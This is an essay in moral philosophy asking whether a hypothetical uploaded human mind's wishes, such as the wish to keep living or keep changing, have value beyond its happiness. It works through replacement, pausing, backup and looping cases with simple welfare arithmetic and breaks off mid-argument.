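# Whether an Uploaded Person's Preferences Count for More Than Its Happiness

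## What an upload is, and what it means to weigh its wishes against its happiness

An uploaded person, or upload, is a human mind that continues as a computer program. The program emulates the person's brain, which lets the person think, feel and want things. Nobody has made an upload, but the idea sharpens an old question in ethics about whether a life goes well because it feels good to the person living it or because that person gets what they want. For most people, most of the time, feeling good and getting what they want largely coincide. But whoever controls the computer can delete an upload, pause it, copy it, run one hour of its life repeatedly, or rewrite what it wants, so its wishes and its happiness can diverge much further than they do in a biological life. The question here is whether an upload's preferences, above all the wish to keep living and the wish to keep changing, have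 a value of their own that is not included in a sum of happiness.

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to record its activity, map its structure and build a working model from both. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define an emulation as a model that matches the brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may write convincingly in the diarist's voice but, asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. They found that, as of 2025, real progress was confined to small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly, with mice and humans still at the proof-of-concept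 stage. After a new map of a male fruit fly's nervous system set off a run of online stunts in September 2026, the neuroscience writer Mineault (2026) clarified in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", noting that such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay.

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher Chalmers (2014) describes several ways to upload a mind. A lab might freeze a brain and scan it layer by layer, destroying it in the process; tiny devices might replace the neurons one at a time; or some future scanner might read the brain and leave it intact. He sees two questions for anyone considering uploading: will the upload be conscious, and will it be me? He leans towards yes on consciousness, because he knows of no principled difference between neurons and silicon that would let only one of them support experience.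 He is unsure enough about identity that he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

From here on, we assume that the upload is conscious and is the same person as the human whose brain it emulates, except in cases that deliberately drop one of these assumptions. Copying makes the identity assumption harder to maintain. In Chalmers's example, a scan leaves the original brain alive, so there is both a BioDave and a DigiDave, and it is natural to think that only BioDave has a right to Dave's possessions and friends. The arithmetic below initially counts two running copies as two people, whichever of them is Dave.

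### Three views of what is good for a person

Philosophers use "well-being" or "welfare" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces the standard three-part classification of theories of well-being to Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Hedonism is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly for the person living it. On the preference view, a life goes well to the extent that the person's wishes come true, whether or not they notice. On the objective list view, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whatever they feel or want.

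Parfit illustrates the differences with a case of deception. Suppose a man strongly wants other people not to deceive him, but they deceive him so well that he never finds out. A hedonist sees no harm to him, since his experience is the same as it would have been without the deception. On the preference view, his life has gone worse because a desire he had about it was not fulfilled. An objective list theorist may agree that his life has gone worse but give the opposite explanation, that he wanted to avoid deception because it is bad for people.

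The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls it implausible that getting what one wants is what makes a thing good. People want to write a great novel because they think it is worth doing, and nobody thinks it is worth doing because it would satisfy that wish. If this is true of all wishes, they only indicate what is valuable and add no value themselves. An example from Parfit supports the opposite view, at least for pain. After taking certain drugs, people report that the sensation is the same but they no longer mind it. Most of us would call such a drug an effective painkiller, which suggests that the pain was bad because they minded it.

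The more plausible preference views count only wishes about one's own life. To show why, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting him cured, and never seeing him again. If the stranger recovers, it is hard to believe that this improves Parfit's own life. The wish to go on living and the wish to go on changing are both about one's own life, so both count.

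### Why "utility" does not settle it

According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that maximises utility, but "utility" has two meanings. Jeremy Bentham, who gave utilitarianism its original form, based it on happiness and suffering. Economists later turned to preferences, because pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, while choices can be observed. In their usage, utility is a number that represents an ordering of preferences.

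Tomasik's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* (2006) compares the two senses. The economists' sense rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences among gambles. Its four conditions are, roughly, that a person can compare any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, has no infinitely strong preferences, and does not reverse a ranking when the same third prospect is mixed into both gambles. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some function u.

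Suppose an upload would most like to carry on, would rather be paused for a century than deleted, and is indifferent between the pause and a gamble with a 70% chance of carrying on and a 30% chance of deletion. If u is 1 for carrying on and 0 for deletion, then it is 0.7 for the pause. If the two ends are instead 100 and −20, the pause gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) = 64. Both scales represent the same wishes, and so does au + b for any positive a. The zero point and the unit are therefore arbitrary, so the 64 doesn't measure how pleasant anything feels, and nobody can simply add it to another person's number.

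The two senses can also rank things differently. One of Tomasik's examples is a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling; his u for fasting is higher than his u for eating, though eating would presumably feel better. (Tomasik also notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the two kinds of utility do coincide, once one allows that people cannot perceive very small differences.)

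If utility just represents preferences, it already fully includes every wish of that person, so it makes no sense to ask whether wishes count for something extra. The question matters only when utility is a sum of happiness. In what follows, "simple welfare calculus" therefore means Bentham's method of adding up happiness minus suffering over time and across persons, and choosing the largest total.

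### A formula for the disagreement

The value of an outcome can then be written

V = Σ (H + λP)

where the sum runs over persons. H is a person's happiness minus their suffering, counted over time as they live through it, so that a fast upload which lives a year in an afternoon gets a year's worth. P, the preference term, is the strength of the person's fulfilled wishes minus the strength of their frustrated ones, and λ is the weight on it. With λ = 0 the formula is hedonism, summed in the Benthamite way. Drop H instead, and the pure preference view remains.

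P follows what Parfit calls the summative version of a desire theory, which assigns a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one, with larger numbers for more intense desires. Unfulfilled desires count even if the person never feels the frustration or no longer exists. Parfit argues for this with the example of an exile whose children's lives go badly because of his mistakes as a parent, though he can never learn of it. If his failure is bad for him despite his ignorance, it is hard to see why it should matter whether he is still alive when it happens.

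Another of his examples illustrates the formula. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. With invented numbers, taking the drug might give H = +2 and P = −5, since a strong wish goes unfulfilled, while refusing it might give H = −6 and P = +5. Refusing is then better for Freud if −6 + 5λ is greater than 2 − 5λ, which means λ is above 0.8. A hedonist has to say that Freud chose the worse option for himself, and so does anyone else whose λ is below 0.8.

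The 0.8 threshold means nothing outside the example because it depends on the units chosen. Parfit is right that the choice of unit makes no difference to a sum of desires, but it matters once the sum also includes happiness. If wishes are measured in units half the size, Freud's scores become ±10 and the threshold drops to 0.4, though nothing about Freud has changed. The units of H and P, and the exchange rate between them, are stipulations. The formula can show only which way a verdict moves as λ grows, and whether any value of λ would produce it.

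The formula has other weaknesses. An upload that is in pain and wants the pain to stop loses points under both H and P. Some will accept that, but anyone who considers it double counting can restrict P to wishes about things other than one's own feelings. Freud's wish to think clearly would still count. Adding preferences up at all may also be a mistake. Parfit rejects the summative theories and finds it more plausible to count only a person's preferences about their life, or some part of it, as a whole. He ends with a composite view, on which it is good to have knowledge, love or rational activity while strongly wanting them, but having them or wanting them alone may have little or no value. No choice of λ captures that, because in a sum each part keeps its value when the other is missing. The formula also has no term for an objective list. Someone who thinks clear thought is good in itself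 can admire Freud's choice with λ at zero, and the same explanation is worth trying whenever a wish seems to matter in its own right.

### Four things "preferences count for more" can mean

The claim that preferences deserve more weight than they get in a simple welfare calculus conflates at least four ideas, and an argument for one may not support the others.

One idea is that wishes are good evidence of happiness. Tomasik guesses that his own selfish preferences match his happiness about 90% of the time, and he asks how an outsider who doubts a person's account of themselves could know that the outsider's own view is more accurate. A hedonist can accept this. Wishes then help to estimate H, but λ stays at zero, and anyone who could measure the upload's feelings directly would no longer need to ask what it wants.

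Fulfilled wishes have *intrinsic value*, meaning value for their own sake, if λ is even slightly above zero. The natural test is to hold happiness fixed by imagining two lives that feel exactly alike from start to finish, and ask whether the one in which the person's wishes came true is better.

A stronger claim is that wishes take *priority* over happiness whenever the two conflict. Under the formula, which one prevails depends on the amounts, as it did for Freud, and enough happiness will outweigh a given wish however high λ is. Someone who thinks wishes should always prevail must replace the sum with a ranking in which no amount of happiness can make up for a frustrated wish. Tomasik considers a person who would refuse one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss. Tomasik would count the refusal as extremely strong but finite, because an infinite weight would swamp everyone else's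 interests.

The remaining idea is that a refusal works as a *veto*, which limits what others may do to a person, whatever the totals are. Tomasik imagines reading someone's neurons and finding that, taken together, they would accept a kick in the knee in exchange for a trip to an amusement park, but the person says no. His intuition is that nobody should kick the person, because that would violate their liberty, though he also feels sorry for the neurons that miss the rides. One can share this intuition and still believe that the trip would have been better for the person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, any theory of well-being is compatible with a strict ban on paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. A veto is also narrower than a wish. It can stop an operator from editing an upload, but it does not by itself oblige anybody to buy the upload more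 computing time.

So a hedonist about welfare can consistently treat wishes as evidence and respect vetoes. A strong feeling that one must not override an upload is therefore, by itself, poor support for a positive λ.

### How wishes and happiness come apart

In a biological life, several ordinary facts link a person's wishes to their happiness. The table lists six things an operator could do to an upload and, for each, which of these facts would no longer hold.

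| Operation | What the operator does | The link that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Erases the program and all its backups | Losing what one wants usually hurts. An upload that gets no warning loses its whole future and feels nothing. |
| Pause | Stops the program and later restarts it from the same state | A person and the world usually keep step. A paused upload can resume its happiness where it left off, but its wish to see a daughter grow up may have lapsed. |
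| Copy | Starts a second program from the same state | A wish usually belongs to one person, with one life to fulfil it in. Now two people want the same marriage, however cheerful they both are. |
| Loop | Returns the program to an earlier state and runs the same stretch again | Pleasant time usually also carries people towards what they want next. In a loop the happiness mounts up and the next thing never comes. |
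| Edit | Changes a feeling or a wish directly | Feelings and wishes usually respond to events and to each other. An edit can make an upload cheerful in a life it rejects, or make it want the life it has. |
| Speed up | Runs the program faster than a biological brain | Happiness and opportunity usually arrive at the same pace. A fast upload can enjoy a year in an afternoon while every wish that depends on slower people waits. |

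Deletion, pausing, copying, looping and speeding up affect what becomes of an upload's wishes but don't change what it wanted when the operation began, so P can be measured against those original wishes. Editing can change the wishes themselves. When it does, someone has to decide whether P should count the wishes the upload had before the edit or the ones it has afterward.

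## A contented upload that is switched off and replaced

In *Value of a Computational Process?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2012) imagines a happy person whose brain is preserved and scanned after a severe accident. They wake up in an emulator, ask everyone to leave them alone, cut off all contact with the outside world, and enjoy finally being able to explore their introverted nature. Someone then proposes switching the emulation off and using the hardware for something else, since no one will know the difference. Kaufman thinks this would be wrong, and infers that the running program is valuable for its own sake, whatever its effect on the world.

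A hedonist can agree with Kaufman. The hermit is happy, and switching off the program would end that happiness, so the case does not yet show that the hermit's wishes matter separately. But Kaufman also wonders whether simpler patterns than a full human emulation might give more value per dollar, which suggests a harder version of the case, in which the operator wants the hardware to run somebody else who would be slightly happier.

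The hermit, Ada, has 300 units of happiness ahead of her, after subtracting any suffering. The newcomer, Bea, would have 305 on the same hardware. Each wants to go on living with strength 40, and each, if the operator lets her run, will eventually have had enough and be content to stop. Ada would get no warning of her deletion and would feel nothing. On the simple welfare calculus, replacing Ada is better because it yields 305 units rather than 300.

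This is a version of the replacement argument, which holds that painlessly ending one happy life is no loss if an equally happy one takes its place. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) takes the argument from the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who remarked that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. The farmer kills one pig but breeds another, and would breed neither if people stopped eating them. Singer says that, on this view, animals are like receptacles for something valuable, and breaking one does not matter if its contents are moved to another without spilling.

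### What a hedonist can say in Ada's defence

A hedonist who wants to protect Ada can't just point to the happiness she would lose, because Bea's happiness more than makes up for it. The usual next step is to consider the side effects of killing, such as grief, fear and the loss of what the dead person would have given others. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, makes this kind of argument about emulations. He would prosecute the deletion of an emulation's last copy as murder, because it deprives the rest of society of a unique and irreplaceable store of knowledge and experiences. But Ada has cut off all communication, and society gets nothing from her store of knowledge as long as she stays isolated. Bea would be just as unique and might share more with others.

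We can also rule out side effects by stipulation. *Replication Ethics* (2017) imagines several terminally ill 21-year-olds whose brains we scan just before they die. Their emulated lives would be equally valuable, nobody would observe them, and the rest of the world would carry on as if no emulation were running. One option is to run the lives one after another on a single computer. Ada's operator does something similar, but starts Bea's turn before Ada's has finished. To a hedonist, the interruption makes no difference in itself, because ten people who each get a tenth of a life on the computer have as much happiness in total as one person who gets a full life, so long as the days are equally pleasant.

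The hedonist might reply that operators could hide a single replacement, but if they regularly replaced contented uploads, other uploads would find out and live in fear. That is a good reason for a law against the practice, though it does not explain what would be wrong with a single replacement that stayed secret. The hedonist also has reason to be cautious because the gap between Ada and Bea is less than 2%, and nobody could estimate the happiness of two future lives that precisely, especially when one has not started. This reason weakens as the gap widens, and it protects Ada only while the operator is a poor judge of happiness.

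A more promising defence changes how the hedonist counts people who do not exist yet. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, describe person-affecting views, on which one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone. They note that Bernard Williams, Derek Parfit and John Broome argue that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, while Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz argue that it can. If it cannot, and a person-affecting view is correct, then Ada loses 300 units when she is replaced and nobody benefits, since Bea would not have been worse off if the operator had never created her. This defence therefore protects Ada even with λ at zero, without appealing to her wishes.

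But suppose neither upload exists yet, and the operator must choose between creating Bea, with 305 units of happiness, and creating a different person with 100. Neither choice is better for anyone, so a person-affecting view gives the operator no reason to choose Bea, though most people would think there is one. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. The simple welfare calculus avoids it by counting Bea's happiness in full, which is also why it implies that the operator should replace Ada.

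### How to score the wish to live

If we add the preference term to the simple treatment of happiness, keeping Ada is worth 300 + 40λ. Replacing her adds Bea's happiness and Bea's fulfilled wish but subtracts Ada's frustrated one, which gives 305 + 40λ − 40λ, or 305. Keeping Ada is better if 40λ is greater than 5, which means λ is above 0.125.

That result depends on treating a frustrated wish as a loss. Someone might instead think that a wish adds value if it comes true and adds nothing otherwise. Or they might think that frustration is bad and fulfilment only prevents something bad.

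| How wishes count | Keep Ada | Replace her with Bea | Keeping Ada is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment is a gain and frustration a loss | 300 + 40λ | 305 + 40λ − 40λ = 305 | λ > 0.125 |
| Fulfilment is a gain and frustration counts as zero | 300 + 40λ | 305 + 40λ | never |
| Fulfilment counts as zero and frustration is a loss | 300 | 305 − 40λ | λ > 0.125 |

If frustration counts as zero, Ada has no protection however large λ is, because Bea's fulfilled wish is worth exactly as much as Ada's would have been. The operator could replace Bea with someone 5 units happier, then replace that person, and so on. Ten replacements would add 50 units of happiness, and the ten people's frustrated wishes to go on living would not affect the total. I see no reason to count this way unless one already thinks that a wish matters only as an opportunity to produce satisfaction.

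The two other methods share a threshold only because Ada and Bea want to live equally strongly. Suppose Bea's wish to live has strength 90. If fulfilment is a gain, replacing Ada is worth 305 + 50λ, which is more than 300 + 40λ whatever λ is. An operator who wanted Ada's hardware could then justify replacing her by designing a successor whose wish to live was at least twice as strong as hers. If fulfilment counts as zero, the strength of Bea's wish makes no difference.

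So the preference term protects the living only if we also assume that creating a wish and then fulfilling it cannot make up for frustrating a wish that somebody already has. Even then, the protection is limited. If Bea had 400 units of happiness ahead of her, λ would have to exceed 2.5, and for any finite λ, a happy enough newcomer would displace Ada.

### Singer's ledger and Fehige's rule

For most of his career Singer was a preference utilitarian, judging acts by how far they fulfil or frustrate preferences. He argued in *Practical Ethics* that killing someone who wants to go on living is wrong, unless other preferences outweigh theirs, because it frustrates that want, even though the victim is no longer around to regret it. He used "person" for a being that is aware of itself as existing over time, and he thought that only such a being can want a future. In his view, animals without this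 awareness were replaceable, unlike persons. He has since softened this contrast, saying in replies to commentators published by the National Humanities Center (2011) that he had come to see the ability to anticipate the future as a matter of degree, partly because of studies of scrub jays. An uploaded human is at the top of any such scale, so the change does not affect Ada.

Singer hoped that preference utilitarianism would explain by itself why persons are not replaceable. But as the arithmetic above shows, if fulfilling Bea's wishes is good, it can compensate for frustrating Ada's. Singer responded by treating preferences as entries in a ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying it cancels the debit without leaving a credit. In a blog post on this "debit view", Kazez (2011) gives an example that makes it attractive. If I trick you into having a burning desire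 for marshmallows and then give you lots of them, it is hard to believe that I have done something good. I seem to have created a problem and then fixed it.

But people almost always die with some unsatisfied preferences, so on the debit view almost every life ends in debt. Kazez compares a universe without sentient beings with two that contain some, and finds that the first is best on the debit view. In *Practical Ethics* Singer concedes that the ledger "will not do" as it stands. He considers adding a minimum level of satisfaction, short of complete, that would cancel the debt. That level might be the point below which a life is not worth living for the person living it. He calls this solution "a little ad hoc".

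In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, the German philosopher Christoph Fehige (1998) defends a similar rule on its own merits. He assumes that a world's value depends only on the preferences in it and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, and calls this antifrustrationism. He writes, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences" (quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*). Ada needs this premise because it implies that Bea's fulfilled wish to live would add nothing, while Ada's frustrated wish would still count against replacing her.

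Taken as a complete theory, though, Fehige's rule can favour deleting Ada. Suppose that if she lives, she will form new wishes with a total strength of 60 that will be frustrated. If only frustration counts, keeping her scores −60 and deleting her scores −40, so deleting her is better even if nobody takes her place. If happiness also counts, keeping her is worth 300 − 60λ and deleting her −40λ, so keeping her is better unless λ is above 15. Counting happiness also helps with the lifeless universe, because a happy life can be worth starting for its happiness even if every fulfilled wish in it counts as zero. H combined with Fehige's treatment of wishes therefore seems easier to defend than his rule alone.

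In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) argues that the debit view is untenable. He also argues that Singer was wrong to use the Non-Identity Problem to argue that animals without self-consciousness are replaceable. McMahan still thinks that persons are not replaceable, but on other grounds. One can therefore reject the ledger without accepting that the operator may replace Ada.

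Singer suggests another explanation, borrowing Shakespeare's phrase "life's uncertain voyage". We could see the lives of self-conscious beings as hard journeys into which they have put hope, desire, time and effort. Stopping Ada halfway would waste what she has put in. Bea has not set out, so nothing of hers is wasted if she never does. This explains why Ada has a stronger claim than Bea without treating every new desire as a debt. It also implies that Ada's claim would be weaker near the end of her life, when she has done most of what she set out to do.

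### Which of Ada's wishes would deletion frustrate?

So far a single number, 40, has represented the wish to live, but a contented person may want many things that give her no reason to stay alive. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive from those that are not, which he called categorical. People want to be comfortable and free of pain if they are going to live, but that doesn't help someone decide whether to go on living. Someone who wants to finish a book or bring up a child has a reason to stay alive, because she has to be alive to do it.

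Deleting Ada does not frustrate her conditional desires, such as a desire for her days to be pleasant for as long as she has any. But if she wants to finish working something out, deletion frustrates that desire, which is categorical. Suppose that only 30 of her 40 units are categorical and that Bea's wishes are the same. The weight on wishes above which keeping Ada is better then rises from 0.125 to 5/30, or about 0.167. If none of her units are categorical, keeping her is never better, however much weight we give to wishes.

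Contentment alone, then, does not give Ada a preference-based claim to her future, but a wish to keep changing might. Someone who wants to learn more, or to find out who she will be in twenty years, wants something that no amount of pleasure today can give her. She also can't fulfil this wish once and for all, so it may go on giving her a reason to live after she has finished any particular project.

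Williams doubted that anyone could keep such desires forever. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has used an elixir to remain 42 for three hundred years. She has become bored and cold, and she finally refuses another dose. An upload could face the same problem, since its program need not age. Gustafsson and Kosonen are less worried. The philosopher Larry Temkin complained that he had listened to his favourite rock music so often that it no longer gave him much pleasure, and they suggest that he try new music. Their advice works only for someone who can still develop new tastes, which an upload whose happiest hour repeats forever cannot do. Ada's reason to go on living therefore depends partly on her ability to change. If she lost that ability, deletion might eventually frustrate nothing she wanted.

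### Whether an unnoticed frustration is bad for anyone

Ada never learns that her wish has failed, and many people will feel that a wish that fails unnoticed harms nobody. Tomasik tests this idea with two examples. In one, a friend leaves you alone in a room with a diary marked private, and you are certain nobody would find out if you read it. A hedonist who judges each act separately might see nothing wrong with reading it. A preference utilitarian who counts desires about the external world can say that you went against your friend's wishes, even if she never finds out. Tomasik pictures these desires as invisible strings that we can step on and break.

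In the other example, a dying grandfather asks you in private to see that his fortune goes to his favourite grandson. If you say nothing, part of the money will come to you, and you can donate it to important charities. There are instrumental reasons to pass on the message, because lying is usually a bad idea and society is probably better off honouring dying wishes. Tomasik asks whether there is any further reason, since he finds it very counterintuitive that anyone could violate a dead man's preferences. But he wants his own wishes about the world to come true, not just to believe that they have, and he is inclined to think, without being certain, that other people's wishes matter in the same way. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also see at least a plausible case that we can benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes.

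A preference view that counts only wishes about one's own life may leave out the grandfather's wish, which is about his grandson, but it clearly includes Ada's. The diary example gives less support to a preference term than it first appears to, because we can object to betraying a friend's trust by reading her diary without believing that this makes her life go worse. Ada asked everyone to leave her alone, so part of our reaction to her deletion may likewise come from respect for her veto.

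The objection has a weakness when a hedonist makes it. If there were no Bea and the operator simply deleted Ada, most hedonists would say that this was bad for her because she would lose 300 units of happiness, even though she would never feel the loss. So these hedonists already accept that something can be bad for a person who never notices it, and they cannot dismiss the frustrated wish just because Ada is unaware of it. To dismiss it, they have to say that happiness is the only thing she can lose. That may be true, but it assumes hedonism, which the objection was supposed to support.

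Singer eventually accepted that position. According to Tomasik, Singer said on the podcast *Rationally Speaking* that he had moved closer to the hedonism of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He now believes that only consciously experienced events matter, although he understands happiness more broadly than raw pleasure and pain. If he is right, λ is zero and his earlier argument against killing Ada fails. The only remaining reasons against killing her are the happiness she would lose, which Bea replaces, and the side effects, which the case excludes.

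Another problem is which wishes to count. On a good day Ada is absorbed in what she is doing and is not thinking about survival. Tomasik calls a desire that someone currently feels an active preference, and one that is only latent in their brain a passive preference. If only active preferences counted, the operator could reduce Ada's score to almost nothing by waiting until she was busy. But passive preferences seem to be endless. One of Tomasik's examples is the preference not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk, which most people satisfy every day without thinking about it. If each such preference earned points when satisfied, everyone's P would be enormous and Ada's wish to live would make little difference to hers. Fehige's rule avoids this because the elephant preference scores zero as long as no elephant picks her up, while the frustration of her wish to live still counts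 in full.

### Pausing her or keeping a backup

Pausing an upload can frustrate its preferences without its noticing and without ending its life. Suppose that Ada lives in a sealed virtual world and has asked to be left alone, but the operator stops her program for an hour and then restarts it from the same state. She can't detect the gap, she loses no happiness, and she goes on to do everything she wanted. Only her wish not to be interfered with is frustrated. If this is bad for her at all, it seems only slightly bad, and any remaining objection may be that the operator overrode her refusal. I think this suggests that most of what seems terrible about deletion is the loss of her future. This is consistent with the preference view, because Ada's strongest wishes are about that future.

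Anders Sandberg, a philosopher who trained as a computational neuroscientist, has written about what makes stopping an emulation bad. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that he thinks death tends to be bad both because the dying person may suffer and because their experience and identity end irreversibly. Ada's deletion involves no suffering, but it is irreversible if the operator also erases every backup. A pause is reversible as long as the file survives and someone is willing to run it. Bostrom and Shulman compare waking up as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and the comparison also fits resuming after a pause.

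Pausing Ada also means the operator need not choose between her and Bea. If Bea lives out her life on the hardware and Ada then resumes hers, the total happiness is 605 and both wishes are fulfilled. Let r be the probability that somebody restarts Ada after Bea has finished. Storing Ada instead of deleting her adds 300r in expected happiness. If fulfilment counts as a gain and frustration as a loss, it also adds 80rλ, because restarting her changes a frustrated wish worth −40 into a fulfilled one worth +40. With λ at 1 and r at only 1%, storage is worth 3.8 units. With λ at zero it is still worth 3, so a hedonist should also keep the file unless storing it is expensive.

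An indefinite pause is different, because if nobody ever restarts Ada, she gets exactly as much of the life she wanted as she would have if the operator had deleted her. The operator can always say that her wish has not failed yet, since she could still be restarted tomorrow, but files get lost. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that someone with a 0.13% chance of dying each year, roughly the rate for Americans aged 30, has a 27% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 0.00022% chance of surviving for 10,000. A stored upload with the same yearly risk of loss would have the same chances, so repeatedly postponing her restart gradually becomes equivalent to deleting her.

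According to BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg (2014) argues in *Ethics of brain emulations* that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human, we may not do it to the corresponding emulation either. He recognises that this could leave us with many damaged emulations that need significant resources and have no realistic prospect of a cure. In an earlier talk, reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he asked when we should pull the plug on an emulation whose existence is not worth experiencing, and whether we should store it indefinitely instead. Storing a damaged emulation at least leaves open the possibility of a later cure. Ada, however, already has a good life, and storing her takes it away for as long as the pause lasts. BioEdge raises the question of whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. Without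 some such right, a promise to store Ada would give her very little.

Sandberg also describes "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and restored from a backup, without the memories it formed after the backup was made. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious AI called Shriya, who dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup, so she has to retake her knitting course. If the backup were ten years old, the loss would be much greater, and if it dated from when she was five, the loss would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel suggests that death might be a matter of degree.

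If the operator destroys Ada and restores her from a ten-year-old backup, a hedonist finds no loss as long as the restored Ada's future is equally pleasant, because Ada has already enjoyed the happiness of those ten years and it still counts toward the total. On the preference view, the loss can be large, because whatever Ada came to want during those years is now frustrated, including her wish to carry on from the point she had reached. Her wish to keep living is at least partly fulfilled, but her wish to keep changing has been set back ten years. An objective list theorist could instead explain the loss by the knowledge and achievements she no longer has.

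So far Bea has been a new person with no wishes until the operator creates her. But she might instead come from storage, like the patients in *Replication Ethics*, with her brain scanned when she was dying and the file kept on a disk ever since. If the hardware will last for only one more life, keeping Ada frustrates Bea's existing wish to live, and running Bea frustrates Ada's. The wishes are equally strong, so they cancel out under all three ways of counting in the table, and running Bea is better by 5 units whatever λ is. Fehige's rule no longer helps Ada, because Bea's wish is not new. If Ada still has the better claim to the hardware, it must be because she is already using it or has refused to give it up, and neither reason depends on how much she wants to live.

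## An upload whose happiest hour is repeated for ever

Kaufman, who imagined the contented hermit, also points out that one could repeatedly run a single stretch of an upload's experience, perhaps its happiest few moments. Suppose an operator does this to an upload called Cora. In the happiest hour of her life, she understands a proof that has puzzled her for weeks, and she ends the hour looking forward to the next problem. The operator has a copy of her program and virtual surroundings from the start of that hour. He runs the hour, restores the copy, and runs it again. Cora remembers nothing of the earlier runs, so she is never bored. But she has always wanted to go on learning and changing, and the loop prevents that.

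Suppose the hour contains 5 units of happiness and her ordinary hours would average 1 after subtracting any suffering. If the hardware lasts 10,000 hours, the loop yields 50,000 units and her ordinary life yields 10,000. If it lasts for ever, both totals are infinite and we can't simply subtract one from the other, but the loop is ahead from the first hour and its lead keeps growing. Nobody's best hour is worse than their average hour, so the simple welfare calculus favours a loop for almost anyone.

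By this calculation, learning is useful to Cora only if it leads to a better hour to repeat. Suppose that after 1,000 more ordinary hours she would reach an hour worth 6. Waiting for that hour and then looping it yields 1,000 + 6(T − 1,000) units over T hours, while looping the present one yields 5T. Waiting is better if T is more than 5,000, but only because the operator can then repeat a happier hour.

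If the loop is bad for Cora, there are at least three possible reasons. It may frustrate her wish to keep changing. It may also deprive her of variety and growth, which an objective list theorist could say are good for people whether or not they want them. Or it may be a mistake to add up the happiness of every run, because the later runs contain no new experience to count. A hedonist could accept this third reason and still keep λ at zero.

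### The same loop for someone who wants it, and for someone with no view

Two more uploads help to separate these explanations. Dan has lived for a long time and, after careful thought, wants his best hour repeated for ever. Eve has no view on loops, and she lives so completely in the present that none of her wishes reach beyond the hour. The second condition is needed because most people who have never considered loops still have wishes that a loop would frustrate, such as seeing a friend tomorrow.

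| Why the loop might be bad | Cora, who wants to keep changing | Dan, who wants the loop | Eve, who has no view |
|---|---|---|---|
| It frustrates a wish | Bad for her | Good for him | Neither good nor bad |
| It prevents growth | Bad for her | Bad for him | Bad for her |
| Its repeats add no new experience | Almost worthless after the first hour | Almost worthless after the first hour | Almost worthless after the first hour |

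Dan's loop may seem a waste, but it is much less disturbing than Cora's. Part of the difference is that Dan has agreed to his loop, while the operator overrides Cora's veto. To remove the veto from the comparison, suppose there is no operator and a hardware fault traps each of them in the same kind of loop. Nobody has wronged either of them, yet the fault still seems worse for Cora, because she loses the future she wanted while Dan happens to get the one he wanted. Neither the value of growth nor the emptiness of repeats can explain this difference, since both apply equally to Dan.

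Eve's case supports the value of growth. A contented two-year-old has no wish to become an adult, but most parents would be horrified if their child's happiest hour repeated for ever. The child would lose friendship, understanding and everything else that comes with growing up, and this loss seems to matter even though she has not yet wanted any of it. A defender of the preference view can answer that she would want to grow up if she knew what it involved. That answer relies on an idealised preference, meaning what a person would want if better informed and thinking clearly. But the natural explanation of why a well-informed child would want to grow up is that growing up is worth wanting, which is what the objective list theorist already claims.

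### How often to count the wish to keep changing

Even if Cora's wish is given weight, the loop can still score higher than her ordinary life. Suppose the wish has strength 40, the same as Ada's wish to live. Over 10,000 hours, Cora's ordinary life is worth 10,000 + 40λ and the loop is worth 50,000 − 40λ, so her ordinary life is better only if λ exceeds 500. If the hardware lasts twice as long, λ must exceed 1,000. Happiness accumulates for as long as the program runs, but the formula counts the wish only once, so a long enough loop outweighs any finite wish.

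One way to correct this is to count the wish for as long as Cora has it. She ends every run wanting to go on to the next problem, and the reset always prevents her. If the wish counts for 4 units an hour, her ordinary life is worth 1 + 4λ an hour and the loop is worth 5 − 4λ. Ordinary life is therefore better if λ is above 0.5, however long the hardware lasts.

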